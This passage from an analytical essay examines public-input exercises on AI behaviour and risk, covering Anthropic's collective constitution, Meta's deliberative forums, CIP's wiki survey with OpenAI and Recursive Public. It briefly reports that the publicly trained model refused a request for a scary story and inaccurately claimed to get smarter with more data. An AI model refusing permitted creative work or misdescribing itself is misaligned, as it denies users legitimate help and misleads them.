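The score runs from 0, when nobody in at least one group agrees, to 1, when everybody in every group does. If 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A statement with 86% and 85% agreement scores 0.731. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would have passed, although average agreement was almost the same. Multiplying the rates favors statements with similar support in every group, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one that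 strongly objects.

Even so, the measure protects a dissenting group less than the "max-min" score that the Collective Dialogues team used, which depends only on the least favorable group. A statement with 99% and 74% agreement would score 0.733 and pass, but max-min would rank it below the statement with 90% and 80%. The product also shrinks as the number of groups grows. Agreement of 86% in each of two groups passes, but adding a third group at 86% lowers the score to 0.64, so the cut-off is meaningful only for this exercise, with its two groups.

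The team chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's own constitution, not because of any view about how much consensus a rule needs. By the team's count, that constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team took the 95 highest-scoring public statements. It didn't want to disrupt a training method that it had only used with a constitution of roughly that length. This was a reasonable engineering choice, but it meant that which public views counted as consensus depended on the length of Anthropic's document. Small differences in wording could then matter a lot. A statement that the AI should always provide balanced information reflecting both sides of the political spectrum scored about 0.73 in the released votes, while a seed statement asking it to be careful about balancing both sides on controversial political issues scored about 0.64.

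Most statements were not controversial. The average score was 0.64 and the median 0.70. The team also calculated a polarization index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares voting "agree" and "disagree". A statement that splits people evenly gets 1. The median was 0.25, which is what a statement would get if, for example, 82% agreed and 7% disagreed. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that public participation might transcend partisan divides.

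That may be too hopeful, because people give up nothing by agreeing that an AI should be honest. Statements that involved giving something up did much worse. One seed statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of both to a lack of consensus across the groups. In the released votes, however, both groups narrowly favored both statements, with 56% to 62% in favor. People disagreed within each group, and many may have approved of whichever value a statement put first. This matters for asking the public about acceptable risk, which is a trade-off by definition. Huang and colleagues say that they did not address conflicts between principles and left the trade-offs to the model.

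*Alignment as Jurisprudence* welcomes the experiment but objects that it is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection by protecting a minority that Polis recognizes as a group, but it does little for a minority spread across the groups. If 12% of each group finds a rule intolerable and everyone else agrees with it, the rule scores 0.77 and passes.

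### From statements to instructions

The team then merged similar statements, so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people submitted it, and reworded the results as instructions to the grader. Anthropic's finished *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* has 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's own constitution. About half the ideas overlap. The public's version puts more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often describes good behavior to encourage than bad behavior to avoid.

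None of the 75 principles concerns whether to build or release a model. A few statements in the vote came closer to that subject. "AI should be controlled and have limits" got 84% agreement from the people who voted on it, but its score of 0.718 was just below the cut-off. "AI should be watched but be useful to everyone" scored 0.78, well above the cut-off, but has no counterpart in the constitution. The team probably left this statement out because it kept only those it could turn into training principles, and a model can't arrange for someone to watch it.

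Other statements became principles, but with a narrower meaning. Participants wrote that AI should never control humans. Under the corresponding principle, the grader chooses the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The statement "AI should only be used as a tool for good", which reads like a demand on the people who use AI, became part of a principle about choosing the response most oriented towards the good. I doubt most participants were thinking of a choice between two chatbot responses.

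Another limit of the format is that a principle can only compare two replies. It can be used to pick the less dangerous one, but not to set a level of danger at which both are unacceptable, or at which nobody should have trained the model. Anthropic's own constitution had the same limit. One of its principles is to pick the response that is "less existentially risky for the human race", and its last 15 principles all deal with threats to humanity or with an AI's own desires, power and identity. The public's constitution has only a handful like that. The organizers had asked for chatbot rules, so this is only weak evidence that the public cared less about such dangers.

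### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained two models the size of Claude Instant, a small commercial model of the time. The Public model used the public's constitution and the Standard model used Anthropic's. The data, training steps and random seeds were otherwise the same, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions. The team also tested Claude Instant 1.2 as a rough check that the training had worked.

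| Test | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language (MMLU), % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's performance in language or mathematics. For the last two rows, paid raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Elo points, which come from chess, turn these choices into a rating. The Standard model's lead of 22 points on harmlessness is small, since it means raters would prefer that model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference only just statistically significant, while Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant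 differences.

The clearest gain was on social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information for an answer. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine categories, which include age, religion and nationality, and less biased than Claude Instant in six. The improvement was especially large for disability, perhaps because the public emphasized accessibility. The Public model also declined more often to give an opinion, which may have helped because the test questions have no proper answer. Anthropic describes the overall difference in bias as clear but small.

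On a test of political opinions, both models' answers were more like those of liberals than those of conservatives. The Public model's answers matched those of every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less than the other model's did, apparently because it refused to answer more often. So a constitution written by a cross-section of Americans did not make the model's opinions more like theirs. That isn't necessarily a failure, since participants had asked for impartiality and not for a model that shared their politics.

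Individual replies reflect the principles, sometimes too literally. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, while the Standard model said it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one, but the Public model, which had a principle favoring the "least scary" response, refused. The Public model also claimed to become smarter the more data it was exposed to, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes, although the public had also voted for accuracy. The team chose prompts likely to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models differed.

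None of the tests directly measured whether the Public model obeyed its constitution. Huang and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the small American sample and the lack of discussion among participants. Anthropic adds that using the same prompts to train both models was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. The company also doubts that the team could have managed the training without close help from the people who invented the method, so an outside group would need a developer's cooperation to repeat the experiment.

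In their ethics statement, Huang and colleagues write that they did not address public input into "organizational or governance decisions". They worry that their work could distract from seeking such input, or that people could wrongly assume their method is wholly suited to it.

### Anthropic's later use of public input

The Public model was a research model, not a product. Anthropic's policy memo *Collective Constitutional AI* (December 2023) calls the project an experiment and suggests that others could adapt the method to particular communities. At least one of the public's ideas did reach a commercial model, though Anthropic chose which ideas to adopt. In the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, and credited this research.

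CIP continued the method with an open-source successor, described in *Community Models*, in which groups without special expertise write guidelines for AI. One group gave legal counsel priority over parole officers, and CIP thinks a panel of outside experts would probably have missed this need.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer constitution that explains the reasons for the behavior the company wants. It said at the time that it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, which differs from holding a vote among 1,002 members of the public. Anthropic also doesn't mention consulting the public when it explains the changes to its safety framework.

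Anthropic's largest recent effort to learn what the public thinks was a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over, which the survey company YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) published the results in June, as the first from the Anthropic Public Record. The sample included people who don't use AI, whom the 2023 screen would mostly have excluded. Including them probably matters, because the roughly 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about every harm on the list, and markedly less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped.

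This survey went beyond chatbot behavior. It asked who should make decisions about AI, and only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. A government role in developing and regulating AI had 71% support. Respondents also each picked the three measures they thought most likely to ensure that AI serves humanity's interests. Legal liability for harm was the most common choice, at 47%, compared with 44% for putting safety before growth, 29% for independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% for slowing AI development for safety.

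Anthropic counts the survey among its ways of getting public input and writes that companies should not set the direction of AI alone. It relates the findings to its proposals for legislation, including government power to block dangerous deployments, but describes no procedure for using the answers to change Claude's constitution or the company's capability thresholds. The published answers would also be hard to use this way. About a quarter of Americans consider a slowdown one of the most useful measures, but the answers don't show which capability should trigger a slowdown or how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify one.

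## What did Meta ask in its Community Forums?

Anthropic's participants voted on one another's statements but never talked to each other, whereas Meta chose a method based on discussion. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced a "Community Forum" in *Bringing People Together to Inform Decision-Making on Generative AI* (2023). Members of the public would learn about chatbots, discuss them in small groups and then give their opinions. The subject was model behavior from the start, since Clegg wrote that the forum would show "how people would like models to behave for nuanced topics".

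Meta held two Community Forums on generative AI, in October 2023 and October 2024, after earlier ones on climate misinformation and on bullying in the metaverse (its virtual worlds). Meta and its partner, Stanford University, number the forums inconsistently, so dates identify them more clearly.

### How Deliberative Polling works

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed Deliberative Polling in the late 1980s. Researchers survey a representative sample, give participants information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again to see which opinions have changed. Governments have used the method for decades. According to Democracy Technologies, an online publication that sent an observer to the October 2023 forum, Meta was the first private company to start such a poll about its own products.

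For that forum, the polling company YouGov first surveyed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, four countries Meta had selected, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). About a third said they wanted to take part. The organizers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would also take a second survey but get no briefing and join no discussion. Of those invited, 1,545 took part, and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second survey.

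The control group is a better comparison than a fresh sample would have been, because everyone in it had also wanted to take part. But the two groups may still have ended up different, since only 39% of the people invited attended the weekend discussions, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey. In Germany, the groups differed significantly on 13 of 36 ratings before the discussions began. YouGov weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots.

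Participants received a 50-page information pack and saw video versions of the material during the event. Each proposal came with arguments for and against it. Meta says it develops such materials with Stanford and other outside experts. For the October 2023 forum, an advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Chang and colleagues don't say who drafted each of the 38 proposals. The second survey repeated the proposals from the first, so participants could not add their own.

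Participants met by video in groups of about ten, in two sessions of roughly three hours. Stanford's software, rather than a person, moderated the discussions. It introduced the proposals, ran the queue of speakers, cut each contribution off at 45 seconds and prompted people who had not spoken. The observer from Democracy Technologies found plenty of substantive discussion, but also groups that sat in silence because people didn't realize they could end their turns early. Some participants kept their cameras off and contributed nothing. At the end of a session, the groups proposed questions, and a panel of six experts answered those with the most votes.

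To estimate the effect of the whole exercise, Chang and colleagues compared the change among participants with the change in the control group:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

For example, one proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to offer the best experience, even without telling the person. People rated it from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). In Brazil, the participants' average fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose slightly, from 5.75 to 5.85, so the effect was about −1.15, the largest in any of the four countries. The American participants' average fell almost as much, from 5.11 to 4.15, but the American control group's also fell, from 5.14 to 4.77, so the effect was only −0.60.

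### The October 2023 forum on chatbots

In the forum, Meta asked what principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users. Some proposals covered how often a chatbot should remind people that it is a machine, which sources it should use, and whether it should draw on local organizations regardless of their human rights records. Others covered the use of past conversations and online activity. The rest covered a chatbot's manner and role, including whether it should be edgy or predictable, risk giving offense, seem human, or respond to emotional cues. They also covered whether it should answer questions outside its intended purpose, serve as a romantic partner, or help a user's relationships with other people.

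Participants accepted most practices as long as the user knew about them. After the discussions, 74% to 84%, depending on the country, favored letting chatbots use past conversations if the chatbot's maker tells the user, but only 25% to 38% favored it if the maker doesn't. They were stricter about romance. Between 73% and 78% wanted developers to train chatbots for friendly companionship only, and about 37% thought informed users should be free to use a chatbot however they like, including for a romantic relationship.

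These are the six largest national changes in opinion. The last column gives the effect on the average rating, calculated as above, where Chang and colleagues report one.

| Proposal | Country | Before | After | Effect (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user (opposed) | United States | 35.7% | 51.8% | −0.60 |
| Design chatbots to be humanlike (in favor) | Spain | 37.7% | 53.7% | – |
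| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user knows (in favor) | Spain | 45.9% | 61.5% | +0.70 |
| Keep an entertaining character from answering questions outside its role (in favor) | United States | 42.7% | 58.3% | +0.28, not significant |
| Remind the user with every reply that it is a chatbot (in favor) | Spain | 21.6% | 6% | – |
| Keep an entertaining character from answering questions outside its role (in favor) | Spain | 41.3% | 56.2% | +0.46 |

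Some of these changes are less impressive than they look. Americans' support for keeping an entertaining character in its role rose by almost 16 points, but the control group's ratings also rose, and the difference between the two increases could be due to chance. Much of the increase apparently came from people who had been undecided, since the share answering "don't know" fell from 23.5% to 12.9% while opposition fell by less than three points.

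In Spain, 11 of the 36 effects were statistically significant, compared with 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. At the usual 5% level, chance would produce about two in each country. So the evidence that discussion changed American opinions is fairly weak, except on the proposal about past conversations. Chang and colleagues reasonably point out that it is also a result if people hold the same opinion after hearing counterarguments for a weekend.

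Meta described the changes in participants' views as larger than they were. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Jennifer Broxmeyer wrote for the company that participants' perspectives changed "by as much as 20.5%" on some questions. In Stanford's tables, that figure is a gain in knowledge. The share of German participants who knew what it means when a chatbot hallucinates (presents false information as fact) rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. Most other gains in knowledge were much smaller. The share of American participants who could pick out an accurate description of how chatbots work rose from 30% to 37% after the weekend, and in Brazil the share fell slightly.

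### The October 2024 forum on AI agents

The forum a year later was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user instead of only answering. It had 887 participants from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Each country's participants formed a separate sample, and another 1,033 people served as a control group, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). Participants used English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic, which presumably left out many people in Nigeria, South Africa and India.

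The two questions were how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. Under these, participants considered 19 proposals. They covered:

- what an agent should remember about a user, and whether the user has to choose this actively
- how often to remind users that the agent is personalizing its replies
- whether the agent should show users which tasks it has completed
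- whether people should learn about AI before they use it
- whether the agent should ask clarifying questions before it produces anything
- whether it should respond to emotional cues in a humanlike way
- whether it may help with a relationship if the other person doesn't know

Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the center that houses Fishkin's lab, gives the direction of the results but no before-and-after percentages for the proposals. Participants preferred active choices to default settings and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks without showing the user what they are doing. The only pair of figures in the summary is for Turkey, where the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants also became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive or that AI will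 make people feel less lonely. In October 2023, agreement with the loneliness statement had risen in all four countries, though hardly at all in Brazil.

Stanford and Meta describe the main finding differently. Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, "especially if" users have transparency and controls. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that they supported it "as long as" users have them. The first wording implies that some support would remain without transparency and controls, while the second makes them a condition. A company designing a default setting needs to know which is right, and only the figures for each proposal can show that.

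### Two forums in November 2025

Stanford then ran a forum for several companies. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* names Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, supported using agents for repetitive or lower-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to autonomous agents that had privacy safeguards and needed the user's final approval. In both countries, participants preferred agents that adapt to their culture, provided that users enter their cultural information themselves and the agent doesn't guess it from their language or location.

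In a separate forum that month, 550 people from the same two countries discussed wearable devices. Meta asked them how expectations of privacy change as these devices spread, and who should decide the rules for the devices. As of 5 June 2026, Meta's list of forums included none held that year.

### Proposals about danger, release and oversight

Risk came up in the forums. The invitation to the October 2023 event, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, mentioned misuse, job losses and dependence on chatbots. Chang and colleagues introduce the subject by noting that some users enjoy a chatbot's unpredictable or "sometimes risky responses", and then ask how much is too much, which is the kind of question a risk threshold answers. But the risk they meant was that a chatbot might offend somebody, and the proposals asked people to choose between edgy and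 inoffensive replies.

In October 2023, the proposal that came closest to addressing dangerous use was that people should be allowed to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds". Support fell a little in every country, to 64% in Brazil, 47% in Germany, 48% in Spain and 42% in the United States. Opponents presumably wanted Meta to block some legal uses, but couldn't say which ones or how much harm would justify blocking them. The answers are therefore somewhat relevant to what a chatbot should refuse, but not to which models Meta should build.

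Majorities in all four countries, from 52% in Brazil to 68% in the United States, also wanted to confine a task-based chatbot to its task. This would restrict one product without making the underlying model less capable.

The November 2025 forum on agents came closer to asking about acceptable risk, because participants had to weigh convenience against the chance of a serious medical or financial mistake. However, a user who approves a mistaken bank transfer is usually the one who loses the money, whereas the victims of an AI-assisted attack would not have approved anything. Participants also asked for users to be able to oversee agents, not for anyone to oversee Meta. The wearables forum asked who should make the rules, but only about devices and privacy.

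None of the proposals in October 2023 was about releasing models, even though Clegg had defended Meta's open approach to research in the announcement of the forum. Meta had released over 1,000 models, libraries and data sets under that approach. Once Meta releases a model's weights, the participants' rules apply only to the chatbots that Meta runs itself. The decision to release the weights may well affect the public more than whether a chatbot tells rude jokes.

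Meta considers a topic suitable for a forum if it is significant, difficult and broad enough to affect "an entire governance category, not just a single product". The acceptable chance of a catastrophe seems to qualify easily, but Meta's safety framework left such decisions to senior managers.

### What Meta did with the results

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, updated in March 2026, gives the fullest account of the forum's effects. Meta says participants' wish for transparency guided features such as user notifications, and their views on past conversations informed its strategy on chatbot memory. It also says the forum helped a team of designers and product experts choose a more neutral default for AI agents.

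Stanford published the results, so outsiders can confirm that these choices broadly fit them, but not that the forum caused the choices. Meta might have added notifications anyway, and it doesn't name a plan that it dropped or reversed because of what participants said. For October 2024, it lists findings but no product or policy change. Its most specific claim is that the earlier metaverse forum played a direct role in the addition of "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection in its virtual worlds.

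Before the October 2023 forum, Meta made no commitment about how it would use the results, and the observer from Democracy Technologies met participants who were unsure why Meta was consulting them. Kris Rose, Meta's head of governance insights, called it a "fair question" whether a company should commit itself in advance. Meta had already made such a commitment to the Oversight Board, an outside body it founded in 2020 to rule on whether particular posts should stay up. It pledged to follow the board's rulings unless doing so would break the law.

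When Stanford released the results of the October 2024 forum, it announced several improvements. Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results, Stanford would hold calls to tell past participants what had happened, and independent researchers would evaluate the data. The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped run the October 2023 forum, reported that many participants wanted such processes to continue, so the calls seem especially worthwhile.

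Participants' answers left Meta a lot of discretion, as a later decision shows. The privacy group EPIC (2025) complained in a letter that Meta did not disclose until 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize content and target advertisements. Participants in 2023 had supported the use of past conversations "to offer the best user experience", provided that users knew about it, but none of the proposals mentioned advertising. Meta could argue that it met the condition by announcing the change. But many participants who supported the use of past conversations probably weren't thinking of advertisements.

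In 2025, nearly two years after participants had spent a weekend discussing how Meta's chatbots should behave, the public also learned about the company's internal AI guidelines from the press. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, published that September, Alice Siu (2025) responded that a small group of people often decides such rules "behind closed doors". Siu is the associate director of the Stanford lab that runs the forums and a co-author of the October 2023 results, so she knows the program well and has no obvious reason to belittle it.

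Siu still thinks the forums are valuable, and cites them and Anthropic's experiment as signs of progress. But she argues that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants policymakers to give companies incentives to consult the public regularly. She also proposes that companies make public input an essential part of product development. That would give people a regular say in how an AI product works, though not necessarily in whether a company should build it.

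## Did any process tied to a developer ask the public about risk?

In June 2023, four months before Meta's first forum on chatbots, CIP asked 1,000 Americans directly about safety. Participants ranked ways to complete a statement about "making AI safe for the public" that began "I want to make sure...". OpenAI didn't run the survey but agreed in advance to join a roundtable with participants, consider the findings and respond to them. OpenAI had mentioned its partnership with CIP when it announced its grants in May, but the survey was separate from the grants.

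The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports a two-week vote by a sample that matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. CIP told people that the process would inform decisions at leading AI laboratories. Its own working question was narrower, namely which risks and harms from language models the public wants to measure and mitigate, and how.

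CIP wanted the answers to help choose evaluations, the tests and studies that show what a model can do and how it affects people. In the OpenAI Forum talk *The Importance of Public Input in Designing AI Systems* (2023), CIP's co-director Divya Siddarth said the team had considered every stage of development, from training data to terms of service. It settled on evaluations because many later decisions depend on them. Evaluations also don't require a consensus. If some people worry about bias and others about manipulation, researchers can test for both. Lama Ahmad, the OpenAI policy researcher on the project, wondered at first whether this was the right question to ask the public, but she came to like it because AI companies could act on the answers.

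### How a wiki survey turns votes into scores

CIP used All Our Ideas, a website for "wiki surveys", in which participants write part of the survey. Salganik and Levy, who created the site, explain its method in *Wiki surveys* (2012). The organizer enters some seed statements. Participants see two statements at a time and pick one, or answer "I can't decide", for as many pairs as they like. They can also add statements, which later participants see once the organizer approves them. The site shows pairs with few votes more often, so that statements added late can catch up in votes.

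A statement's score estimates how likely it is to beat a randomly chosen rival when a randomly chosen participant votes. The site calculates it from wins and losses:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

For example, a statement with 66 wins and 32 losses scores 67, and one that nobody has voted on scores 50. CIP presumably used this formula, since it describes its "Priority Score" as the site's ranking by wins and losses.

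The formula counts every vote equally, so someone who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of someone who votes once. It also gives as much credit for beating an unpopular statement as for beating a popular one. Salganik and Levy's more elaborate statistical model accounts for both problems, and in their two case studies its scores had a correlation of about 0.95 with the simple formula's scores. These flaws therefore probably didn't change CIP's ranking much.

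A bigger problem for a question about risk is that pairwise choices reveal only relative preferences. Every vote produces one win and one loss, so the scores center on roughly 50 whether participants find the whole list terrifying or trivial. A score of 67 doesn't mean that 67% of people think a concern is serious, let alone that they consider the risk unacceptable. The forced choice does have one advantage over Anthropic's Polis exercise, because participants had to put one concern ahead of another, whereas in Polis people could agree with nearly everything.

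### What participants ranked highest and lowest

After moderation, the pool contained 136 statements, of which CIP had written 92 and participants 44. CIP's seeds covered types of harm, the people affected, and how often and by whom risks should be measured and reduced. These were the five highest and five lowest statements, in shortened form:

| "I want to make sure..." | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
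| There is enough regulation to make AI good for society | 66 |
| Controls can check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| AI is used to help people, not to hurt them | 64 |
| AI is not used for subversive purposes, and people with access to its development are transparent | 63 |
| People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
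| The model does "just repeat" what its user will agree with (perhaps a typing error for "doesn't") | 37 |
| AI models are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI models are free to speak as they wish, like people | 33 |
| Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

Participants had written all of the top five statements. If authorship had made no difference to rank, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 330. The result may be partly because participants' statements were more uneven. In one of Salganik and Levy's case studies, the New York mayor's office asked for ideas for a greener city, and residents supplied eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas even though their ideas scored lower on average than the office's. But the residents' ideas outnumbered the office's by almost ten to one, while CIP's participants wrote only a third of the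 statements. CIP's seed statements had probably missed something people cared about.

CIP then sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. Oversight, understanding and governance came first, ahead of every category about a specific risk. Misuse was fourth, followed by performance and truthfulness, and then by "advanced AI", which included systems taking over or developing survival instincts. The category for a system's ethics and behavior, including toxic replies and how human a system appears, was closest to what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were asking the public about. It came eleventh. Attachment to chatbots as romantic partners, which Meta put to its forum that October, was near the bottom.

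CIP concludes that people are more concerned about good governance than about specific risks. This is plausible, but it depends on how general the statements were. Enough regulation would presumably deal with scams, weapons and bias, so a person who is very worried about weapons could sensibly prefer a statement about regulation to one about weapons alone. Also, three of the top five statements were about harmful use. The numbers of statements listed for the categories add up to 166, so either the categories overlapped or CIP counted some statements more than once.

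The evidence on overreliance is weaker. The top statement combined a wish for understanding with a worry about overreliance, and voters couldn't vote on the two separately. The category on critical thinking and other mental abilities ranked twelfth. CIP's other evidence comes mainly from the roundtable with OpenAI, for which it picked six volunteers after interviewing the first few who responded. One said she saw herself becoming dependent on ChatGPT and compared it to the way GPS has weakened people's sense of direction. Another feared that once AI makes better decisions than people, governments will rely on it and people will lose control over their lives.

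### Why the ranking could not set a threshold

A laboratory can use a ranking of this kind to decide what to test. CIP's misuse category included biological weapons, for instance, and CIP suggested evaluating how capable a model is of malicious use. Suppose a laboratory ran such a test and found that a model doubled an amateur's chance of producing a dangerous pathogen. The survey would not help anyone decide whether that increase was too much, because participants compared concerns only with one another. They did not say what level of danger should rule out releasing a model, or how likely a catastrophe would have to be before its risk became unacceptable.

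The moderators narrowed the range of answers further. Besides duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and irrelevant statements, they removed statements that CIP "could not action on", such as "We(humankind) should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL." Removing that statement makes sense if the only aim is to choose evaluations, since it can't be turned into a test of a model. But it is also a clear answer to how much AI risk to accept, namely none, and the other participants never got to vote on it.

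It might not have done well. The statement comparing AI to nuclear weapons stayed in the vote and finished third from last. It was the most drastic of the statements CIP lists as most and least popular. To argue that people want regulation, CIP cites the two statements that finished lower, which call for less control, but not the nuclear weapons statement. Participants seem to have disliked both extremes. However, the nuclear weapons statement also fits badly after "I want to make sure", so some people may have voted against the grammar or the comparison rather than against strict regulation.

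*Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) overview of its work with companies and governments, lists when to release models and "what constitutes appropriate risk" among the choices that a few people make for everyone. CIP also acknowledges in it that participants' main concerns went beyond evaluations and had more to do with governance and oversight. In a sense, participants had answered a broader question than the one CIP had planned to use the survey for.

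CIP's six recommendations partly followed the answers. It asked companies to monitor the effects of models after release, create evaluations for overreliance, show that they enforce their usage policies, share data on how people use their products, explain the technology better, and create forums for public input. It also discussed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which includes capability thresholds, as the nearest thing to a plan for monitoring released models, and criticized the policy for leaving out scams, disinformation and hate speech. CIP did not propose public input on the thresholds, although the forums it recommended could include it.

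### Whether OpenAI changed anything

In *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, published on OpenAI's forum site on 29 September 2023, Andresen wrote that the survey would "inform model evaluations and release criteria". CIP makes the same claim on its overview page. Release criteria are the conditions a model must meet before a company releases it, so if the claim were true, the public would have influenced a decision very close to setting a capability threshold.

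OpenAI didn't mention release criteria in its written response, which takes up two paragraphs near the end of CIP's report. The company said it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and attended the roundtable. It agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and said it had already discussed the risk in the system card for GPT-4 (the safety document published with that model). It also listed its grants and its network of outside testers as ways for people to contribute. OpenAI promised to advance research and partnerships in line with the recommendations, but didn't name a new test or set a deadline. It did not respond to the request for evidence that it enforces its usage policies.

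OpenAI had agreed to attend, consider and respond, and it did. The stronger promise about release criteria came from Andresen's article and the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) page, and there is no good evidence that anyone kept it. Neither OpenAI's response nor *Alignment Assemblies* (2023), CIP's review of its first nine months of work, identifies an evaluation or release rule that changed because of the survey. CIP writes in the review that most such processes, including its own, are advisory, depend on voluntary commitments and "create little accountability".

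OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows little sign of influence either. Its April 2025 version set no capability level for overreliance, the public's top concern. OpenAI may have tested for overreliance outside that framework, but a later test wouldn't prove that the survey had mattered, because the company had identified the risk before CIP's survey.

In the July talk, Ahmad had explained that OpenAI would act on public input slowly because building it into a model's training could have unintended consequences for a great many users. She accepted that delay might make the process somewhat less legitimate, and suggested that OpenAI could discuss its decisions publicly and say why it did or didn't act. OpenAI could easily have done this by replying to each of CIP's recommendations.

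### What the Recursive Public project found about oversight

Recursive Public, one of the ten projects that received OpenAI's grants, let participants write their own agenda. In *Recursive Public*, Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023) describe the project as a pilot by vTaiwan (a Taiwanese community that runs public consultations), the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organization.

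In their grant proposal, vTaiwan and Chatham House planned to start with a question "proposed by the OpenAI team" on whether an AI's answers about women's rights and LGBTQ rights should change with the local culture. The finished project kept this question, one of OpenAI's eight suggestions, for a later round and started with a much broader one, which MySociety's *Learnings from Recursive Public* (2024) gives as "What should be top of the agenda as humanity develops and deploys artificial intelligence?"

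Participants could therefore propose limits on development, and some of their statements came close to doing so. The agenda-setting exercise on Polis produced 389 statements. Devine and colleagues report a consensus against a world government, a "global AI governance agency" or any similar authority supervising AI development. Participants also opposed placing all AI development in a single company or state body, an idea that came mainly from people thinking about artificial general intelligence. They favored a permanent global forum on regulation and wanted AI companies to be responsible for reporting on the safety of their models. They voted 83 to 4 for a statement that civil society, academia, industry and the open-source community should take part in global regulation.

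These results concern who should oversee AI, not how much danger an overseer should allow. Someone could reject a world agency and still want every national government to ban certain models. Agreement was also lower on international governance than on digital rights or conservation.

The participants weren't a representative sample, and the organizers didn't claim they were. The organizers had no recruitment budget and recruited through social media, newsletters and personal contacts. In the international group of 528 people, about half lived in the UK, about half worked in or around AI, and roughly 65% were men. People who work on AI may well be more wary of an agency with power over AI development than the public is.

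The standard for consensus in the analysis was also low. A statement needed more than five votes, with at least 75% of voters giving the same answer. If opinion were evenly split and six people voted, at least five of them would agree by chance about one time in five. The statement on global regulation had far more than six votes, but Devine and colleagues don't give the vote count for the consensus against a world agency.

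In the later round, on rights and culture, the organizers asked about model behavior again. A youth group of 327 people split over whether AI should follow universal principles or adapt to local ones. They rejected, by 195 votes to 74, the statement that ChatGPT should follow a country's laws even where those laws don't respect human rights. In twelve statements, participants called for careful regulation of AI instead of answering the question. Those statements drew 186 votes in favor and 13 against in total.

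vTaiwan's results usually go to Taiwan's parliament for a decision. Recursive Public delivered its results to OpenAI, which had not committed to basing a decision on them. Devine and colleagues recommend that a follow-up focus on one concrete company decision and give participants limited power over it. They also warn that the public may agree on broad questions but divide over narrower ones. At a meeting of about 40 people in Taiwan, for example, most agreed that AI companies should not determine whether an output is biased, but they argued heavily over who should have the final say.

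## Why did the questions stop at model behavior?

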